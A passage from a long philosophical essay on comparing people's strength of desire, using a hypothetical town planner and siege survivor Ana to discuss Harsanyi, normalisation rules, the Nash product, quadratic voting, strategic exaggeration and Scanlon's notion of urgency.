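With *sf* + *p*, it looks as if hunger has raised Ana's stake in food, while with *f* + *p*/*s*, it looks as if hunger has lowered her stake in parks. The two formulas lead the planner to opposite decisions, yet no evidence about choices could favour either one. So even a complete psychological law describing how sieges change people's choices would not show whether Ana wants the reserve more than Ben wants the park. (The example adapts one of Broome's, in which past drinking strengthens a taste for whisky.)

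Unlike Robbins, Broome was sure that people's wellbeing can be compared. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he took the failure of Harsanyi's method to refute the view that all information about wellbeing must come from preferences.

Greaves and Lederman examine whether a better version of the method could work. They think extended preferences make sense. A patient can prefer to be cured while knowing that she never will be, and in the same way Ben can prefer being Chloe to being Ana while knowing that he is Ben. The difficulty is in deriving facts about who is better off from many judges' rankings, because those facts have to fit both what people want for their own lives and what all the judges agree on.

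These can conflict. Suppose Ana and her fellow survivor Dora would each prefer the reserve to the park for herself. Suppose also that every judge, including the two of them, would rather be Ana with the park than Dora with the reserve, and would rather be Dora with the park than Ana with the reserve. Then Ana with the reserve is better off than Ana with the park, Ana with the park is better off than Dora with the reserve, Dora with the reserve is better off than Dora with the park, and Dora with the park is better off than Ana with the reserve. This is a circle, so it can't be a ranking of how well off anyone is. These preferences are odd, but someone could hold them and still be rational and well informed in the ordinary sense. Such circles become possible once judges may disagree with people about what is good for those people, as an academic might think that even somebody with a banker's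 tastes would be better off in a university.

A defender of the method could insist that fully rational judges never rank lives contrary to the facts about who is better off. But then, if rational judges disagree about two lives, there is no fact about which is better, and among millions of judges somebody will disagree about almost any pair. If even one rational person regarded education as a curse, it would be untrue that a life with more education is better than an otherwise identical life with less. Hardly any comparisons between people would hold, and the one between Ana and Ben probably would not.

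The defender could instead insist that fully rational judges always agree. But this reply is circular, because a judge would then count as rational only if their preferences matched the facts about who is better off, and those facts are supposed to come from what rational judges prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that someone with true beliefs about arithmetic believes it.

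They recommend giving up on extended preferences and sketch two replacements. One derives comparisons between people from the structure of each person's own ranking, as do rules that rescale everyone's utilities to a common range. The other treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If the second view is right, Ana may simply want the reserve more than Ben wants the park, though the planner would still need a way to find out whether she does.

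### Rough comparisons

Some decisions don't require exact comparisons between people. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen pointed out that we can say the burning of Rome harmed the other Romans more than it pleased Nero without knowing precisely how to convert Nero's delight into their misery. Under Sen's proposal, known as partial comparability, we allow a range of possible scales for each person's utility, add up the utilities under every combination of scales, and rank one option above another only if its total is always higher. The narrower the range, the more options we can rank.

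Suppose the planner records that Ana prefers the reserve by 7, and that Ben and Chloe, who share a scale, each prefer the park by 2. Let *k* be the number that converts Ana's utilities to their scale. The reserve wins if 7*k* is more than 4, or *k* is more than about 0.57. If everyone accepts that *k* is between 0.75 and 3, the town should build the reserve, and it can decide this without settling the exact figure. Later the town chooses between the pool and the library. Ana prefers the pool and Ben prefers the library, by the same small number on their own scales. The answer now depends on whether *k* is above or below 1, and the accepted range allows both, so the method gives no ranking.

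This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it identifies which decisions don't depend on the disputed number. But it doesn't supply the range for *k*. Somebody who suspects that Ana is merely more expressive than her neighbours might allow *k* to be as low as 0.5, and then the reserve no longer wins every time. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) develops a related model in which some pairs of mental and physical states are comparable and others are not. Pivato argues that the model also suits changes in one person's psychological identity over time, so it might apply to Ana before and after the siege.

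Another possibility is to ask each person only which improvements matter more to them. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, imagines football fans who want World Cup tickets. One fan, who may be richer, values three tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another, who may be poorer, values them at $100, $40 and $20. Moving from the second-best ticket to the best is worth $500 to the first fan and $60 to the other, so a planner who added up dollar values would give the best ticket to the first fan. Gerasimou's method gives it to the other fan, because that step matters more to them than moving from the worst ticket to the second-best, while for the first fan it matters less.

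Ana would gain nothing under this method by exaggerating the importance of everything tenfold, because her improvements would stay in the same order. The same would be true if everything really did matter ten times as much to her. The method protects the planner from exaggeration by ignoring amplification altogether. Gerasimou states that the method rests on an assumption about when two people's rankings are comparable.

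### Suffering or expressiveness?

Harsanyi admitted that empathy has limits. If a group claimed to get enormous enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art, and he couldn't see its appeal however hard he tried, he might have no way to tell whether they really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He thought such cases were rare, because most moral and political decisions concern ordinary pleasures and calamities. Hunger is ordinary, but starving in a siege isn't, at least to Ben, so he might find Ana's terror as hard to assess as Harsanyi would find the art. He would need other evidence that she suffers more than he does and doesn't just express it more strongly.

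An observer could judge the strength of a person's desire by what they do. Harsanyi's example is somebody who risked their life to escape a government that had barred them from university. He took this as a reasonably sure sign that education was extremely important to them, and thought society should give high priority to helping them get it. Such behaviour is good evidence of sincerity, since few people risk death just to impress others. But it shows only how much the person wants an education compared with what they put at risk. Somebody whose life had become barely worth living might take the same risk for a much weaker desire. Gerasimou also notes that utilities derived from gambles mix the intensity of people's preferences with their attitudes to risk. Hardship can make people more or less willing to take risks, so two equally desperate survivors could behave quite differently.

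Spending has a similar weakness. If Ana would pay more for the reserve than Ben would for the park, she may want it more or she may just have more money. Greaves and Lederman observe that economists who add up gains and losses in money to avoid interpersonal comparisons are in effect making one, because they assume an extra dollar benefits everyone equally, however rich they are.

Physical signs are also harder to fake than words. Greaves and Lederman suggest that if wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, similarities between brain states could provide a basis for comparing people. But researchers have to learn what a brain scan or blood test means by checking it against something else, usually people's own reports, which Ben doubts. Trauma can also change the physical signs. In 1995, Rachel Yehuda and colleagues reported that Holocaust survivors with post-traumatic stress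 disorder excreted less of the stress hormone cortisol than survivors without the disorder. A planner that treated low cortisol as a sign of calm would have judged the survivors with the disorder to be the calmer group. Physiology might therefore reveal that someone is only pretending to be upset, but it is a poor guide to which of two sincere people is suffering more when their bodies respond differently.

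Finally, Ben could ignore feelings and compare what is at stake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues imagine a person whose refusal to wear a mask would spare them some inconvenience but make someone else severely ill. They think that, intuitively, we should give more weight to the preference against illness. This comparison depends on needs that nearly everybody shares, so it doesn't matter how dramatically people express themselves. Dora's need for food would count as much as Ana's, although Dora says little about it.

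The drawback is that real differences in suffering become irrelevant too. A shortage in the town would leave Ana no hungrier than Ben or Chloe, so the need for food gives her no larger claim than theirs. That need may be an excellent reason to build the reserve, but it applies equally to all three. To give Ana a larger claim, the planner would have to recognise a need for peace of mind and judge how badly she lacks it, which means interpreting her distress after all.

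### Choosing the exchange rate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also discusses a theorem of Harsanyi's that AI researchers have used to justify adding up preferences. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. Equal weights have no definite meaning, though, until somebody has fixed the scale for each person's utility, since doubling someone's utilities has the same effect as doubling their weight.

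Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any comparison between people needs a normative justification that utility theory alone cannot provide. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other but does not determine which preferences are acceptable, so it gives no reason to put severe illness ahead of inconvenience. Most people who accept the mask example do so because they think illness matters more, and they would not change their minds if the reluctant mask-wearer turned out to have a very large utility scale.

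This doesn't make comparisons impossible, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest partial comparability as one way to proceed. Broome and Harsanyi would add that there are facts about who gains more, even if preferences alone can't establish them. However that dispute is resolved, the planner's designers have to put Ana's utilities on some scale before adding them to Ben's. They should be able to give a reason for their choice of scale, whether they regard it as an estimate or as a moral decision.

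Doubts about comparison don't by themselves justify leaving Ana's history out. If the evidence can't show that she wants the reserve more than Ben wants the park, it can't show that she wants it equally or less either. A planner who treats the two desires as equally strong is therefore assuming an exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's, just as a planner who doubled Ana's would be. Somebody who accepts Robbins's argument can still support counting everyone equally, but they have to defend it on moral grounds, as he did.

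## What happens to a desperate preference when everyone gets an equal scale?

If no evidence can settle the exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's, the town can set one by rule. Normalisation does this by rescaling each person's utilities to a common range or spread, so that nobody counts for more by having a larger scale. The simplest method, the zero-one rule, scores each person's worst outcome at 0, their best at 1, and everything else in proportion. It goes back at least to John Isbell's *Absolute Games* (1959). Relative utilitarianism, as economists call it, rescales everyone this way and then chooses the option with the highest total.

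Whether this helps Ana depends on how the siege changed her. Showing why requires a second issue, because if residents were choosing only between the reserve and the park, each resident's favourite would score 1 and the alternative 0, and the rule would be equivalent to a majority vote.

Suppose the town can also keep the library open late, whichever project it builds, and all three residents want this. Ben and Chloe each value the park over the reserve by 3 and late hours at 7. Before the siege, Ana valued the reserve over the park by 2 and late hours at 8. Reallocation changes her numbers to 9 and 1, while amplification multiplies both by four, to 8 and 32. Late hours will pass in every case, so they matter here only because they show how much each resident cares about something else.

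Ben's best package is the park with late hours, and his worst is the reserve with ordinary hours. These are 10 apart, so rescaling divides all his numbers by 10. Ana's range is also 10 before the siege and after reallocation, but 40 after amplification.

| Ana's state | Raw sums (reserve against park) | Rescaled sums (reserve against park) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the siege | 2 against 6: park | 0.2 against 0.6: park |
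| After reallocation | 9 against 6: reserve | 0.9 against 0.6: reserve |
| After amplification | 8 against 6: reserve | 0.2 against 0.6: park |

Either change is enough to win Ana the reserve on raw sums, but only reallocation is enough on rescaled sums. Amplification quadruples both her preference for the reserve and her range, so the preference goes from 2 out of 10 to 8 out of 40, which is the same share.

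Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give these shares a concrete meaning. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst. Before the siege, Ana would have been indifferent between the park with late hours and a lottery offering an 80% chance of her best package and a 20% chance of her worst. Swapping the park for the reserve was therefore worth 20 percentage points to her. After reallocation it is worth 90 points, and after amplification it is worth 20 again. Karni and Weymark assume that society should be indifferent when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength on this measure and everyone else is indifferent. Combined with Harsanyi's conditions, this assumption leads to adding up zero-one utilities. They describe their measure as a normative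 judgement and acknowledge that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not".

If the siege left Ana feeling everything four times as keenly, the rule leaves out a real difference by design. One defence is that nobody could detect that difference from her choices anyway. The rule also protects survivors who have gone numb. Someone who cares a quarter as much about everything as Ana once did, with values of 0.5 and 2, still gets 0.2 for the reserve. But the rule doesn't help Dora if she has stopped wanting food security in particular.

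More strangely, adding a proposal that nobody opposes can change the result under this rule. Suppose that after reallocation, somebody adds a plan to repair the town well, which Ana values at 10 and Ben and Chloe at 2 each. Ana's range grows to 20 and theirs to 12. Her preference for the reserve now counts for 0.45 and theirs for the park count for 0.25 each, so the park wins by 0.5 to 0.45, although nobody has changed their mind about either project. This violates Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to drop the requirement that the collective ranking not depend on how intense people's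 preferences are. A planner that measures intensity without comparing people directly has to measure each preference against the same person's other preferences, so the result depends heavily on which other proposals are on the list.

### Hausman's argument

Most supporters of the zero-one rule have defended it as fair. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended it on different grounds, then used it to argue against the view of welfare that leads to it.

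That view equates a person's welfare with how far their preferences are satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they feel about it. If all we know is how each person ranks outcomes, Hausman argues, we can compare people only by whether they are at the top of their ranking, at the bottom, or somewhere in between. Counting the outcomes above and below a person's position doesn't help, because there is no natural way to count outcomes, and allowing gambles makes their number infinite. Measuring the gaps between outcomes doesn't help either if the scale is infinite in both directions, since everyone is then infinitely far from the top and the bottom. But if each person's scale has a top and a bottom, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare people is to match the tops and match the bottoms.

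Hausman argues that Ana's worst outcome can't be worse than Ben's, because at the bottom of their rankings neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. He also argues from a change in preferences. Suppose Ben, at the bottom of his own ranking, acquires exactly Ana's preferences and is at the bottom of those too. His preferences were wholly unsatisfied before and still are, so on the preference view he is no worse off. But if Ana's bottom were lower than his old one, he would be worse off, which is a contradiction.

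The scale in this argument covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options on the town's agenda. Hausman accepts the awkward consequence that people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. Ana can imagine the siege coming back. Suppose that would be 90 points worse for her than the worst package on offer, while Ben's and Chloe's worst fears are only 30 points below the worst package for them. The memory that made Ana desperate for the reserve then widens her range to 100, while theirs are 40. This reduces the weight of her preference for the reserve, which even after reallocation counts for 0.09, against 0.15 for the two who want the park.

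Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, similarly objects that, under the rule, two people at their respective best outcomes are equally well off even if one is depressed and the other is happy. If Ana got the reserve and late hours but remained miserable, the planner would have to rate her as highly as a cheerful Ben who got his park.

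Hausman agrees that such results are implausible, and attributes them to the preference view. He argues that if this view can compare people only through the zero-one rule, and the rule gives morally unacceptable comparisons, then welfare must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences. Ruth Weintraub (1996), in a critical note of the same title, rejects Hausman's arguments that the rule is the only one possible. She adds that if a theory of welfare has to give acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories may also fail. Hausman's reasoning seems strongest against the literal version of the preference view. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, distinguishes how much a person prefers an outcome from how far that outcome satisfies their preferences. Someone who thinks Ana's intensity reflects a real difference in how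 much she wants something can use that distinction to argue against setting everyone's worst outcome at the same level.

The planner's designers therefore can't claim that the zero-one rule measures who gains more unless they also accept that a survivor who now wants everything four times as much has no more at stake than before. They can still defend the rule as a fair procedure.

### Equal spread instead of equal range

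Equalising the variance of each person's utilities, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, may be fairer than equalising the range. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord recommend this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory an equal say, but they regard comparing people as formally the same problem.

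They object that the zero-one rule depends only on the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Once both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Under the rule, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even though she is almost certain that the absolutist theory is wrong.

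A similar imbalance could arise between people if trauma led a survivor to sort everything into "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose there are ten possible town plans. Ben spreads his scores evenly from 1 to 10, while Ana, the survivor, gives five plans the same high score and the other five the same low score. Under the zero-one rule, the gap between any of Ana's safe plans and any of her unsafe ones counts for as much as the gap between Ben's best and worst plans. If we instead divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, Ana's gap is 2 and Ben's is about 3.1. Ana still gets a strong say about safety, but her gap counts for less than Ben's because she puts every plan at one extreme or the other.

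In the three-person example, the two methods give the same winners. When all four packages count equally, Ben's and Chloe's preferences for the park are worth 0.79 each, or 1.58 together. Ana's preference for the reserve is worth 0.49 before the siege, 1.99 after reallocation and 0.49 after amplification.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for equalizing variance. In the first, everyone starts with a flat utility function, which assigns every option the same value and so has no influence. Each person then gets an equal allowance for moving away from it. If we measure the distance moved in the ordinary geometric way, equal allowances mean equal standard deviations. If only the largest single movement counts, they mean equal ranges, as under the zero-one rule. The second argument draws on the theory of voting power and concerns how much a tiny increase in a person's weight would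 improve the expected result by their own standards. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for everyone.

These arguments make variance a reasonable way to give people equal say, but they don't show that it is the only way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that ordinary distance is not obviously the right measure. They also favour calculating the spread over every decision a person might face, partly because a calculation confined to one decision can't show that it matters more to some people than to others. The wider calculation would avoid reducing the decision to a simple vote, but the planner would need to know how much the reserve matters to Ana compared with everything else in her life.

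They also distinguish several reasons for normalising. Somebody might believe that people's true ranges or spreads are equal. Or they might think that these differ, but that it would be unfair to let a "utility monster", with enormously strong preferences, control everything. Or they might think that there is no fact about how people's scales compare, and that the rule is an equitable agreement. An amplified Ana gets the same number in each case, but only someone normalising for fairness would knowingly discount a real difference.

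### Multiplying instead of adding

Amplification also has no effect on a rule that multiplies people's utilities and chooses the option with the largest product. John Nash proposed this rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It needs a zero point for each person, so we set the value of each resident's worst package to 0. The two packages without late hours then have a product of 0, because each is somebody's worst. The products for the other packages follow, with Ana's utility first in each.

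| Ana's state | Reserve with late hours | Park with late hours | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the siege | 10 × 7 × 7 = 490 | 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 | Park |
| After reallocation | 10 × 7 × 7 = 490 | 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 | Reserve |
| After amplification | 40 × 7 × 7 = 1,960 | 32 × 10 × 10 = 3,200 | Park |

The winners match those of the zero-one rule. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by some number *k*, every product grows by the same factor:

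$$(k\,u_A)\times u_B\times u_C = k\,(u_A\times u_B\times u_C)$$

Amplification makes *k* equal to 4, which turns 490 and 800 into 1,960 and 3,200 without changing their order. The order depends on the proportion by which each person's utility rises or falls. Before the siege, the reserve would have raised Ana's utility by a quarter, from 8 to 10. After reallocation, the reserve raises her utility tenfold.

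The product can differ from the zero-one rule in closer cases. If Ana's range stays at 10, the zero-one rule chooses the reserve once she values it at more than 6, while the product chooses it above 5.1. This is because multiplying penalizes options that leave one person with very little more than adding does.

Moving a zero point changes those proportions, and so can change the winner. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), Christian List classifies kinds of utility information by which statements still hold after rescaling. If a planner may stretch each person's scale separately but not shift its zero, the planner can tell whether somebody is above or below zero but can't compare the sizes of two people's gains. The Nash product needs exactly this information, so anyone using it has to find a meaningful zero for each person instead of a common unit.

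That is no easier in Ana's case. Suppose the planner sets zero at the worst thing each resident can imagine. For Ana, that is a new siege, 90 points below her worst package. For Ben and Chloe, it is 30 points below theirs. After reallocation, the reserve with late hours scores 100 × 37 × 37 = 136,900, and the park with late hours scores 91 × 40 × 40 = 145,600. The park wins because, measured from the siege, the difference between the two projects is small even for Ana.

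There is some evidence that people find the option with the largest product more reasonable than the one with the largest sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults, recruited online, to advise an imaginary health department. In each scenario, participants chose the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives or cut the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the first proposal would save the groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second $1, $101 and $101, and the third $51 each. The second has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product.

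The researchers generated every scenario in which each outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and tested a sample of those in which the two rules disagreed. Some participants saw a bar chart, where the option with the largest sum covers the most area. Some saw a three-dimensional chart, where the option with the largest product fills the most volume. Others saw both charts or neither. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios where they agreed.

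| Charts shown | Rules disagree: chose the product's option | Rules disagree: chose the sum's option | Rules agree: chose the shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33%. The preference for the product is clear, and it was strongest among people whose chart should have nudged them towards the sum. The bottom row is less convincing because, without charts, only 42% chose the option that was best under both rules. Many of these participants may have found the numbers confusing or used a simpler rule of thumb, such as looking for an even split. Asking for a "compromise" may have encouraged that. However, participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, when the two gave different answers, and to a rule based only on the worst-off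 group.

The experiment doesn't directly test what people would think about Ana, because Moore and colleagues gave every group's outcome in the same units, such as dollars or days. Participants never had to decide what to do about a group that wanted its dollars more desperately. The results suggest that people dislike leaving somebody with almost nothing so that others can have a lot. That dislike would help Ana after reallocation, when the park would leave her with 1 point out of a possible 10, but the results give little guidance about amplification. Moore and colleagues also estimated that the sum and the product disagree in about 17% of scenarios with randomly chosen outcomes, but in only about 1.5% of cases in a large dataset of everyday moral dilemmas and 0.7% of cases in a dataset about driverless cars.

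### An equal budget

Instead of rescaling people's utilities for them, the town could let the residents do it themselves. In quadratic voting, each person gets the same budget of credits to divide between issues, and the cost of votes on an issue is the square of their number. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the one before, it makes sense to stop buying when the next vote is no longer worth its price. If people think a vote is equally likely to be decisive on every issue, they will buy votes in proportion to how much they care. (In some versions people buy votes with money, which gives more influence to the rich.)

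With 100 credits each, Ben and Chloe would each buy 3.9 votes for the park and spend the rest on late hours. Before the siege, Ana would have bought 2.4 votes for the reserve. After reallocation she would buy 9.9, enough to beat the 7.9 against her. After amplification she would still buy 2.4, because caring more about everything doesn't give her more credits. These figures are the equal-variance scores in different units, since squared costs and an equal budget give everyone the same sum of squared votes.

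An equal budget works less well once residents anticipate how their neighbours will vote. Everyone can see that late hours will pass, so nobody has a reason to spend credits on them. Ana puts all 100 credits into the reserve and gets 10 votes. Ben and Chloe do the same for the park and get 20 between them. The park wins however strongly Ana feels, just as it would in a simple majority vote. An equal budget reveals how strongly people feel only when spending credits on one issue means giving up influence over another whose outcome is uncertain.

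### Paying people to be desperate

Any rule that rewards reported intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate, and exaggerating is easy when the rule adds up raw scores. Before the siege, Ana could have claimed to prefer the reserve by 7 instead of 2 and beaten her neighbours' 6. Ben could then have claimed to prefer the park by 50. With no common scale to check their claims against, the result would depend on who was more willing to lie.

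Equal scales remove the benefit of pretended amplification, where someone exaggerates all their preferences at once. People can still gain from pretended reallocation, where they exaggerate one preference at the expense of others, because reallocation is the only change that equal scales reward. If Ana had hidden her interest in late hours and reported values of 10 and 0, her preference for the reserve would have counted for 1, against 0.6 for her honest neighbours. She would have got the reserve, and late hours too, because Ben and Chloe want them.

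Abram Demski suggests in *Comparing utilities* that the best strategy under a zero-one rule is to give every outcome above some threshold a 1 and every outcome below it a 0. If people can't lie about their preferences, they have an incentive to acquire extreme ones. Demski compares this to political outrage and black-and-white thinking. The incentive would be cruel to survivors. If Ana's fear gives her a larger say, recovering from it reduces her influence, and a politician who wants the reserve has a reason to keep reminding her of the siege.

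Demski reports that equal variance makes honesty the best strategy if everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. That condition seldom holds in real elections, and the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski that quadratic voting encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting. Even where people share beliefs, honesty may have a drawback. If the planner recognised that late hours were certain to pass, it would measure only the spread between the reserve and the park, and everybody's preference would again count the same.

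Strategic reporting doesn't always remove intensity from the result. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyses what happens when people report false utilities to a relative utilitarian planner who is dividing a stock of goods. One stable outcome, and under certain conditions the only one, is roughly the division they would reach if they started with equal incomes and traded in a market. Somebody desperate for food could still get more of it by accepting less of other things. But the whole town shares a reserve and a park, so Ana can't take a larger portion of the one she wants.

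Designers and outsiders can cheat as well as residents. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how people could bias an AI system that follows society's combined values. Designers can decide whose values count, ask loaded questions, or choose a method of aggregation that favours their own side. Outsiders can hack the system, spread propaganda or, in the extreme case, kill people who hold rival values. Baum lists both equal votes and extra weight for strongly held values as ethically defensible, and points out that this variety makes manipulation possible, since a designer can adopt whichever defensible rule gives the result they want. They can do this without falsifying any data. If amplification has made Ana's values 8 and 32, a designer who wants the reserve can argue for raw sums on grounds of welfare, while one who wants the park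 can argue for equal scales on grounds of fairness.

As a safeguard, the town could choose its rule before anyone reports their preferences. This would make it harder for designers to pick a winner, but it would give residents more time to work out how to exploit the rule. The planner could also ask about dozens of issues at once, without revealing which are close, so that people who put everything into one demand risk losing something else they want. But residents would have to answer many more questions without understanding what their answers will do, which could weaken the legitimacy that Gabriel hoped voting would provide. A cap on anyone's influence would limit the damage from lying, but it would also restrict people who are sincerely desperate.

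The town could also give extra weight only to confirmed survivors, so that Ben could not get it by acting distressed. But Ana would then have to prove what happened to her, perhaps with medical records, witnesses or an interview about the worst months of her life. Records often disappear in a siege. Some survivors would rather lose the vote than describe what they went through, and those with the most shameful or painful memories may be the least willing to speak. Whoever held the files would also have a list of the town's most vulnerable people. And confirming Ana's history would still not show how strongly she now feels, since Dora has the same history and barely prefers the reserve.

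Less intrusive checks are cruder. The town could use old address lists to give extra weight to everyone who lived in the besieged district. This would spare Ana the interview, but it would also include people who escaped before the food ran out. The town could instead accept personal statements, investigate a few at random and penalize fraud, but then some real survivors would be accused of lying because they couldn't remember dates or find a witness.

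Baum suggests that an AI system could combine people's stated values with a separate ethical standard, for example by following what people want only when that doesn't greatly reduce total happiness. In the town, the planner might guarantee everyone a minimum supply of food and put the remaining money to a vote. Ana and Dora would then both be safe from hunger without having to prove or perform desperation. Someone would still have to decide the size of the guarantee, and Baum notes that designers can manipulate standards of this kind too.

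## Is a stronger desire a stronger claim on others?

Suppose the planner can finally measure desires perfectly, and finds that Ana prefers the reserve by 7 and that Ben and Chloe each prefer the park by 2. Nobody is exaggerating, and the numbers are all on the same scale. The reserve wins on total strength of desire, 7 to 4. Whether the town should therefore build it depends on why one person's desires should matter to anyone else.

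### If welfare is getting what you want

One answer is that you benefit people by helping them get what they want. This follows from the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which Hausman criticised. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), most or all supporters of the theory think satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, gives a standard version in exact terms. Take every stretch of time during which somebody wants something for its own sake, and multiply the intensity of the desire by how long the stretch lasts. Add up the results for satisfied desires and subtract the results for frustrated ones:

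$$\text{welfare}=\sum_{\text{satisfied}}(\text{intensity}\times\text{duration})-\sum_{\text{frustrated}}(\text{intensity}\times\text{duration})$$

If Ana wants food security with an intensity of 8 for thirty years, having it adds 240 to her well-being, and lacking it subtracts 240. If Ben wants it with an intensity of 3 for the same period, the figure is 90. A planner that accepts this formula and tries to do the most good has to give Ana's desire more influence. It also has to give more weight to a fear that has lasted for decades than to an equally intense enthusiasm that will fade within a year. Heathwood notes, however, that supporters disagree about whether duration matters.

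Several arguments support the theory. It is hard to believe that we could benefit Ana by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Other theories list goods such as friendship and knowledge, but a desire theorist can explain why these seem good for everyone, since almost everybody wants them. If somebody truly had no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they would do that person no good. The theory also respects people's own account of their lives. Harsanyi called this the principle of preference autonomy, and wrote that in judging what is good for a person "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". That should appeal to survivors, who often deal with officials and doctors who think they know better. If Ben tells Ana that a park would do her more good than a pile of grain, she can reply that this depends on what she wants for her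 own life.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that challenges any theory that adds up satisfied desires. Somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The formula counts this as a great benefit, but Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. The siege did something similar to Ana. If it raised the intensity of her desire for food security from 4 to 8, and the town then builds the reserve, her total over thirty years is 240 instead of 120. The formula would therefore count the siege's lasting effect on her desires as an improvement to her life, even though the siege itself was terrible.

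Heathwood discusses several repairs. One is to count only the desires that people want to have, but that would exclude people who never think about their desires. Another is to count only desires for things that appeal to the person, not those that merely drive what they do. This might deal with the addict, but it could also make Ana's desire count for less, since dread may drive her towards the reserve without her finding anything attractive about it.

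Parfit's case seems to me​an less for Ana than it first appears.

It is a good objection to creating strong desires in order to satisfy them. Once somebody is addicted, though, cutting off the supply would be cruel, even if the craving should never have existed. So a planner could treat frustrating an intense desire as bad without treating satisfying it as equally good. That would still favour Ana, because the park would frustrate a desire of 7, while the reserve would frustrate desires that add up to 4.

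### The monument and the meal

Even if satisfying Ana's desire would benefit her most, it doesn't follow that she has the strongest claim on her neighbours' help. Scanlon (1975) questions that step in *Preference and urgency*. He starts by noting that almost every moral theory needs a standard for comparing what different people gain and lose. He calls a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise, so an objective standard can still take some account of preferences.

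Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The monument matters more to him than the food, so by a subjective standard his claim to help with the monument is at least as strong as his claim to food. But most people who would feel obliged to feed him would not feel equally obliged to carry stones for him, even if both took the same effort. Scanlon concludes that the strength of a stranger's claim, which he calls urgency, depends on what the interest is and need not match how much it matters to the stranger.

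The example is hard to dismiss because it compares two desires of the same man, so Robbins's doubts about comparing different people's satisfaction don't apply. Even a perfect measure of how strong each desire is wouldn't change anyone's mind about the example.

Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, reads Scanlon as using urgency to separate help we owe people from help that is merely generous. Porter objects that this makes "urgent" just another word for "important". On Porter's own account, a consideration is urgent when it requires us to stop deliberating and commit ourselves, as when a doctor has to treat a patient before the test results arrive. In Ana's case, if no shortage is in sight, the town has time to think about the reserve, so protection against starvation isn't urgent in Porter's sense, but residents may still owe it to each other.

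Scanlon was much more confident that people use objective standards than that they can justify them. He described the available reasons as "inconclusive and possibly circular". If somebody asks why food gives the man a stronger claim than the monument does, we might answer that food is more important to his welfare. The man disagrees, so we need other evidence of its importance. We might then cite people's strong claims to food, but those are what we were asked to justify.

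One solution is to hold that some interests matter more than others, whatever anybody wants, but then we need to explain what makes them matter. Scanlon also considered a more modest defence, that people with very different preferences can all accept an objective standard as a way to settle their disputes. The man may not share his neighbours' view of food, but he can see why they won't let his religion determine what they owe him, since he would not want theirs to determine what he owes them. This defence seems more promising, but it has a drawback for survivors. A standard that everyone can accept will probably consist of needs that nearly everyone recognises, so it may leave out the unusual needs that experiences like theirs can create.

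### A song in the market square

Emil also survived the siege. The besiegers played a particular dance tune over loudspeakers before each bombardment, and Emil wants the town to ban it permanently in public. His desire is exactly as intense as Ana's and has lasted just as long. The desire-satisfaction formula therefore gives both desires the same value, but many people will feel that Ana's has the stronger claim.

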